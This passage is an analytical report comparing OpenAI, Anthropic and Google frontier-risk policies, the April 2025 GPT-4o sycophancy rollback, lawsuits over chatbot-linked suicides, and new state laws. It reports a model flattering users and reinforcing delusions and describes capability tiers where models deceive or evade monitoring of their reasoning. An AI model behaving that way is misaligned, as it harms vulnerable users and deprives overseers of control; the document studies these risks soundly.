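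A company therefore cannot judge how effective a manipulative model is by counting its manipulative sentences. It also cannot rely on a single study, because results for one topic did not predict results for another, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

The comparison with cards has a weakness. A conversation may affect people more than cards do because it holds their attention or helps them understand a complicated choice, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may explain the large effects in finance. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts any change of mind, including one that followed a good argument. In health, the cards were unusually convincing, which may have made the model look weaker.

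These studies also measured outcomes far less serious than severe harm. Deliberately causing serious damage to participants would be unethical, so the researchers used petitions and small sums of money. They suggest that minor harm to many individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society, but they did not test this. They also studied only text conversations in which the model did the manipulating, not cases where people use a model to write material for an influence campaign. Google DeepMind has shown that a company can measure part of the problem before release, but deciding which result would indicate severe harm still takes a good deal of judgement.

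### Manipulation returns to an OpenAI document

In May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the EU. The framework defines harmful manipulation as strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. This covers political damage that is hard to fit into the Preparedness Framework. The bar for severity is also lower than in the Preparedness Framework, as the definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

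OpenAI still had no threshold for manipulation and called its approach exploratory. By contrast, it set out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, and said that it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it wrote that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand, especially for influence operations. The law had led OpenAI to include manipulation in one of its documents again, but the company's view of how to handle it was much the same as in April 2025.

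One practical argument for that view is that an influence operation may consist of thousands of ordinary-looking requests, and its effect depends on where the results appear and who believes them. Anthropic makes a similar argument for one of its monitoring methods, which summarises individual interactions and then looks for patterns across an account. It says some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, may be visible only in aggregate. A pre-release test of a single conversation would probably miss such an operation, and Google DeepMind's studies were not designed to find one.

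Monitoring can show a company that a user discussed an election with a model, but usually not whether the user later voted differently. Experiments like Google DeepMind's can at least detect a change of mind. Monitoring also begins only once people have the model, which is a serious drawback if the model is the kind Mowshowitz described. OpenAI's approach is therefore easier to defend for ordinary propaganda than for the Critical level it once defined.

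According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company also has a legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, that assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Anthropic's harm framework

Anthropic introduced its harm framework in 2025 to help staff think about damage of every size. It has five broad dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic’s New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today’s Models*, the psychological dimension includes effects on people's ability to think, the societal one covers communities, institutions and shared systems, and the autonomy one covers people's freedom to make their own decisions. The societal and autonomy dimensions include the damage from manipulation that OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out.

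Within each dimension, Anthropic considers how likely the harm is, its scale, who would suffer it, how long it would last, what would cause it, how much the technology would contribute and how feasible it would be to reduce. Likelihood resembles OpenAI's "plausible" criterion, scale resembles "severe", and the technology's contribution resembles "net new". A risk must meet all of OpenAI's criteria to enter a tracked category, whereas Anthropic weighs its factors together. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, so it still considers harms that nobody can test for.

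Anthropic does not explain why it avoids formal grades, but the factors would be difficult to combine into one score. A common scam may cost many people a little money that they can recover, while a rarer harm may leave a few people with lasting psychological damage. Anthropic also does not need a single line between acceptable and unacceptable harm, because under the framework it can choose among several responses, such as adding an instruction to Claude's prompt, blocking an answer, warning a user or closing an account. The disadvantage is that outsiders who suspect Anthropic of treating similar harms differently have no score to check.

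One example is Anthropic's review of how people might use computer use, the tool that lets Claude operate software, with financial software and banking platforms. It found a risk that unauthorised automation could lead to fraud or manipulation. According to Enterprise AI World, the framework helped the company identify where it might need more monitoring and enforcement without making the tool less useful. Another example is refusals. A model trained to be more helpful may share dangerous information, while one trained to be more harmless may withhold information people need. Anthropic reported that it reduced unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet while keeping strong safeguards against truly harmful content.

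Anthropic also has outside experts test its policies with difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, to find out when Claude might give outdated information about voting. It then added a banner directing users to reliable sources such as TurboVote. This product change addressed a modest risk to an election and didn't involve a capability threshold.

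The scaling policy applies a narrower test. In version 2.2, effective from 14 May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which accompanied an earlier revision, had already assigned misinformation, incitement to violence, hateful behaviour and fraud to the Usage Policy.

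The harm framework informs the Usage Policy and its enforcement, but sets no threshold above which a harm falls under the scaling policy. For example, an influence operation of any size falls under the Usage Policy, and Anthropic would look for it mainly by monitoring how people use Claude, as OpenAI does with its own models.

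## 2025 and 2026: psychological harm to chatbot users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, but the framework's three tracked categories do not include flattery or any other way a chatbot might damage a user's mental health. Anthropic and Google have no capability threshold for this harm either. All three companies deal with it through their harm policies, and families and state governments are now challenging OpenAI's record in court.

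### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

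The fault came from training. In the last stage, a model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*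 (2025), quotes the company's first, shorter explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked fine, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to different versions, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested the model by talking to it said it "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

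OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no release test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Users who reward a model for agreeing with them during training will probably also rate it well in a trial. OpenAI relied on the good numbers over a few testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

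The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added release conditions. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned early trials with volunteers for some launches. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had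 been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. It said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that it had failed to block some content because its classifiers underestimated the content's severity. In September, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to improve its responses to people in distress.

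On 27 October the company published estimates of how many people such changes concerned, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, with the previous GPT-5 in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 92% (27%) |
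| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 52% | 91% (77%) |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 97% (50%) |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of conversation looks like and how a model should respond. It then estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. The first two columns of the table are less certain than the rest because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, testing a million people would flag about 10,000 healthy ones and at most 100 sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. It also warns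 that some users appear in more than one row, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

The test scores come from a separate exercise, in which OpenAI built a set of more than 1,000 conversations for each subject from examples likely to produce a bad answer. A score of 91% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

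OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to score it, so a high automated score mainly shows that the training worked as OpenAI intended. The clinicians' comparison is better evidence that the answers improved, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and some had helped write ideal answers. Neither measure shows whether users were better off afterwards.

OpenAI already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm, and it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. It also revised the Model Spec to state some existing aims more explicitly, including that ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress.

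### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's tests of Claude before release also cover self-harm, and Google's guidelines for Gemini exclude instructions for suicide and other self-harm.

Google's frontier threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest to covering psychological harm to users. But it applies only to misuse, so it would not cover a model that flatters users because of a mistake in its training.

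In August 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The chatbots gave inconsistent answers to less extreme prompts that could still lead to harm. The companies have since replaced the models in that study, so its results are weak evidence about their current products. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to demand stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

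### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had acted as his suicide coach and isolated him from his family and friends. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI. In a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge had allowed most of that family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

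OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from years before he first used it. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers filed seven suits in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

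By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most plaintiffs allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with design defects, because OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

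On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company and its CEO, Sam Altman, of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

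Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent on the product. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

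The suits also cover dangers outside OpenAI's harm policies. The attorneys general raise concerns about AI agents that act against their users' intentions, citing OpenAI's admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The states are using consumer protection law against dangers that OpenAI handles separately, in its harm policies and its frontier framework.

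OpenAI says that its safeguards for teenagers reduce exposure to material on self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that it works with outside experts (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls, in August 2026. The company conceded that "no system can be perfect" but said many competitors lacked comparable protections (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

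### Psychological harm and OpenAI's five criteria

If OpenAI assessed psychological harm to users against its own five criteria for a tracked category, the results would be mixed.

A causal pathway is plausible, because training that rewards agreement can produce a model whose replies encourage impulsive acts or confirm a delusion, and a user in crisis may act on those replies. However, the first criterion requires a pathway to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, so the number of people seriously harmed in this way matters.

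OpenAI can measure this harm only in part. It can test how a model answers a person in distress, but it requires tests of capability that closely track the potential for severe harm. Sycophancy is a fault in behaviour rather than a capability, and a more capable model may have less of it. Testing a model's answers also cannot show how many users will be injured.

One death is far below OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The harm could meet this third criterion only if OpenAI added up injuries to many separate users.

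Whether the harm is net new is debatable. People encouraged one another's delusions and despair long before chatbots existed. But an outcome can also count as new because of its scale or cost, and no person could talk privately with hundreds of millions of people at once. To classify the harm as net new, OpenAI would still have to identify additional injuries on a scale impossible with the tools of 2021.

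The fifth criterion, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is the hardest to apply. A death can't be undone, and it affects the family immediately. But if the outcome is thousands of deaths over months or years, OpenAI has time to notice a pattern and change the model, as it did within days in April 2025. The harm therefore meets this criterion if OpenAI considers each death separately, but a single death is not severe enough to meet the severity criterion.

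### Adding up harm across a billion users

A simple calculation shows why the total could matter. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Take one billion as a fixed group of people, and suppose that using the chatbot gives each of them some very small additional risk of death or grave injury over a year:

additional injuries = number of users × additional risk per user

The risks in this example are hypothetical. A risk of one in ten million would mean 100 additional injuries a year, one in a million would mean 1,000, and one in 100,000 would mean 10,000. OpenAI does not define "thousands" exactly. If it means at least 2,000, the group would reach that level at a risk of two in a million.

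The October 2025 estimates allow a second version of the calculation. If 0.15% of a billion users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, that would be 1.5 million people. If ChatGPT's answers led to a death or grave injury that would not otherwise have happened for about one in 750 of them, the total would reach 2,000 deaths and grave injuries. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would be a mistake, because many of the same people may appear in more than one week.

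Neither version is evidence that ChatGPT has injured anyone. The 0.15% is an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and many of them may have had such thoughts before they opened the app. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with this many users will have some who are in crisis. The number that matters is the risk ChatGPT adds, which OpenAI has not estimated. Researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to the chatbot. They might find no added risk, or find that ChatGPT, by persuading people to seek help, prevents more injuries than it causes. An average could also hide serious harm to a small group, such as people with delusions, if other users benefited.

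The framework does not settle whether OpenAI should add up separate injuries in this way. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of victims, without requiring that a single event affect them all. There is also some precedent for adding up separate events, since OpenAI describes the danger from High cyber capabilities partly as a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and the danger from High biological capabilities as more frequent terrorist attacks. But the fifth criterion refers to an outcome that people feel immediately or cannot remedy, which suits an attack better than a total that grows one user at a time. In its later compliance framework, OpenAI explicitly counted deaths from "a single incident".

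### Release conditions

Before April 2025, OpenAI's harm policies already allowed certain safety evaluations to block a launch. In May it promised to extend these release conditions to personality and other behaviour. The new condition applies to every launch, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers a deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. A minor update would normally qualify only if it brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so the framework probably did not apply to the GPT-4o update.

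In other respects, the condition is less firm than OpenAI's rules for tracked categories. For those categories, OpenAI publishes the threshold that triggers the rule and the procedure for deciding on a release, which a board committee oversees. When OpenAI announced its changes in May and October 2025, it gave no passing score for sycophancy or emotional reliance and did not say who would decide whether a model had passed. Staff must run any test in the standard set, but that alone does not require them to hold back a model that does badly.

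The Preparedness Framework also leaves room for judgement, since OpenAI gives no number for when it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. But outsiders can compare a decision under the framework with a published threshold and procedure. They have much less information for judging whether OpenAI should have blocked a model for being too agreeable.

Companies have some reason to treat the two kinds of risk differently. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic model in about a day, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen, and real use may expose faults in tone that tests miss. These reasons justify releasing a model the company has doubts about only if any harm stays minor until the company notices it. Restoring an older version also does not help a user who has already acted on the newer one's advice.

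## July 2025 to July 2026: laws add a third kind of document

California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the threshold for serious harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, compared with thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In response to that law and a European code of practice, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a compliance framework explaining how the company meets its legal duties. Both companies also kept their voluntary frameworks. Google appears to use one document for both purposes.

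### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models may pose "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and have a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. All three companies signed it.

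The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society.

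This wider duty could cover subjects that companies otherwise leave to their harm policies. Systematic discrimination by a widely used model might count as a risk to fundamental rights, and a chatbot that worsened delusions in many users as a risk to public health. A single biased answer would not qualify, because a systemic risk has to be large in scale and come from what the most capable models can do. The second condition may also rule out sycophancy, which is more a fault in training than an advanced ability.

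METR (2025) turned the chapter into a sample framework in which an imaginary developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether they are acceptable. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether they judge its risks acceptable. The code therefore makes acceptable risk a condition of release, although each company decides for itself much of what "acceptable" means.

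### State laws in California and New York

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law failed in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Newsom then convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, followed in 2025.

Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a frontier model would contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

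- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. A cyberattack in which a criminal uses a model but directs every step would not meet the second condition. An influence operation would rarely meet any of the three, so harmful manipulation probably entered the companies' compliance documents because of the EU code. The deaths alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI happened separately, so they would not count as a single incident.

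SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not specify a test result that would stop a launch. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised it for letting companies decide how to carry out their safety measures. The company argued that a legal duty would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

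New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of these models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework.

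Developers must report some incidents that are far less serious than a catastrophe, such as losing control of a frontier model in a way that injures one person. The public may not learn of these incidents, because the state's public records law does not apply to the reports.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have to register. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

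Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills and international rules. The same few measures recur across them, including a safety framework for a set of severe harms, public disclosure of that framework, and risk assessment.

### The two compliance frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). When it announced the framework, Anthropic listed the risks of cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the list on the company's Transparency Hub also included harmful manipulation.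 The framework uses tiers to judge what a model can do in these areas, and it also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed on 28 May 2026. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California and, in the EU, the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the code. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in EU law. Its definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

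This bar is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI looks for much the same abilities under both. For chemical and biological weapons, Tier 2 in the compliance framework is the same as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, which concerns help for novices, and Tier 3 matches the Critical threshold. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that can teach a novice to make a known agent could contribute to an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills thousands.

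Tier 3 for cyberattacks also closely resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had met that threshold, so Astra seems to belong in the top tier of both documents.

The tiers for loss of control have no direct equivalent among the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories. A Tier 1 model can reliably finish complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily to do so. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the world's leading experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks tied to self-improvement.

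To decide whether a model has reached a new tier, OpenAI starts with tests that can be run on many models and adds expert red teaming or outside evaluations where needed. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what might later undermine that judgement.

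OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, though the company's safety leaders and executives can propose changes. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with California's law.

OpenAI uses the same four risk categories that the EU code specifies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists discrimination or harm to users' mental health as a separate category in its compliance framework. OpenAI may consider other risks in the fuller EU version, but the public documents do not yet include a new category resulting from the code's wider duty.

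### Why Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary frameworks

OpenAI said it wanted to keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The framework can use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and it does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of how it manages these risks.

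Anthropic's reasons are similar. It wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. It also chooses to keep the policy narrow "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face", and covers additional or different legal requirements in a separate document.

A company may also keep ambitious promises out of a compliance document to reduce its legal risk. Regulators can hold it to what it publishes under the law, so such promises are safer in a voluntary policy. Neither company gives this as a reason.

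A researcher at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the separation was unnecessary, and tentatively welcomed Google's apparent decision not to follow it. Having two documents makes it harder to find out what a company has promised. For example, Anthropic's best-known safety policy doesn't include a threshold for cyberattacks.

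### Google's single framework

Google faces the same pressures, and the four domains in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework cover roughly the same ground as the EU code. Loss of control falls under machine-learning research and misalignment, which includes the risk that a model undermines human control. This version also sets out a five-step process in which Google identifies risks, assesses the model without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. The GovAI researcher thought this made it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

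Google does not state which laws its framework is meant to satisfy, and the framework does not use California's figures of 50 people or $1 billion. Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. New York's rule is stricter because it sets a deadline and applies to some incidents that injure only one person. Google may have separate internal procedures for these duties.

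The Tracked Capability Levels that Google introduced in version 3.1 extend the framework to "significant but not severe" harm. There are two of them:

- In the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a model reaches the level if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that could cause significant harm.
- For misalignment, a model reaches the level if it understands its own situation well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

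When a model reaches either level, Google assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate safeguards. Unlike at a critical level, it does not have to prepare a safety case. For misalignment, it repeats the assessment periodically and considers high-risk uses inside the company, because a model could undermine oversight there before customers have access to it.

The GovAI researcher welcomed these earlier warnings but pointed out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The weapons levels are otherwise almost identical, so which process applies depends on this distinction. The researcher also found the misalignment level vague and wanted to know which tests would show that a model had reached it.

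The new levels set lower thresholds for dangers that were already in Google's framework. They do not extend it to harassment, bias or self-harm. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it says it may add more levels. Google DeepMind still lists version 3.1 as the newest on its website.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and stopped treating its thresholds as absolute conditions for release. Anthropic (2026) said the older versions had led it to build better safeguards, such as classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but described three problems with those versions.

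First, it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

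One of the other two problems was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The other was that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and said achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

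Instead of fixed conditions, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that it grades itself against, and regular risk reports. It also made some promises that depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

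GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow. But it warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still relied largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
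|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again, and required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report |

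The research threshold has been especially hard to define. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

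The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework has yet to appear, and OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version when it classified Astra in September.

### Which risks appear in which document

The table compares the five documents. "Threshold" means the company has published a capability level for the risk, whatever name it uses for that level.

| Risk | Anthropic: scaling policy | Anthropic: compliance framework | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: compliance framework | Google: Frontier Safety Framework |
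|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Covered | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Covered | Research only | Covered, but still under study | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Covered | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered | Not tracked | Covered, no threshold | Exploratory threshold |
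| Automated AI research | Threshold | Not listed separately | Threshold | Part of loss of control | Threshold |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Threshold | Covered | Partly, as research | Threshold, mostly exploratory | Threshold |

The mismatch between Anthropic's compliance framework and its scaling policy is clearest for cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses them in the compliance framework, and the first version of the scaling policy covered them, but version 3.4 contains no threshold for them and no explanation for the omission. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists cybersecurity among the "other domains" it studies, along with discrimination, child safety and election integrity.

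Yet the company treats cyberattacks as a potential catastrophe when it advises governments. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the proposal lists four such risks, including the large-scale discovery of software flaws. As evidence, Anthropic cited its own model Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser.

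Although its scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, Anthropic restricts what most customers can do with its models in cybersecurity and lets professionals apply for wider access. Someone who read only the scaling policy would therefore underestimate how seriously the company takes cyberattacks. The compliance framework's list of categories, in turn, omits Anthropic's separate threshold for automated research.

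### One incident with 60 deaths

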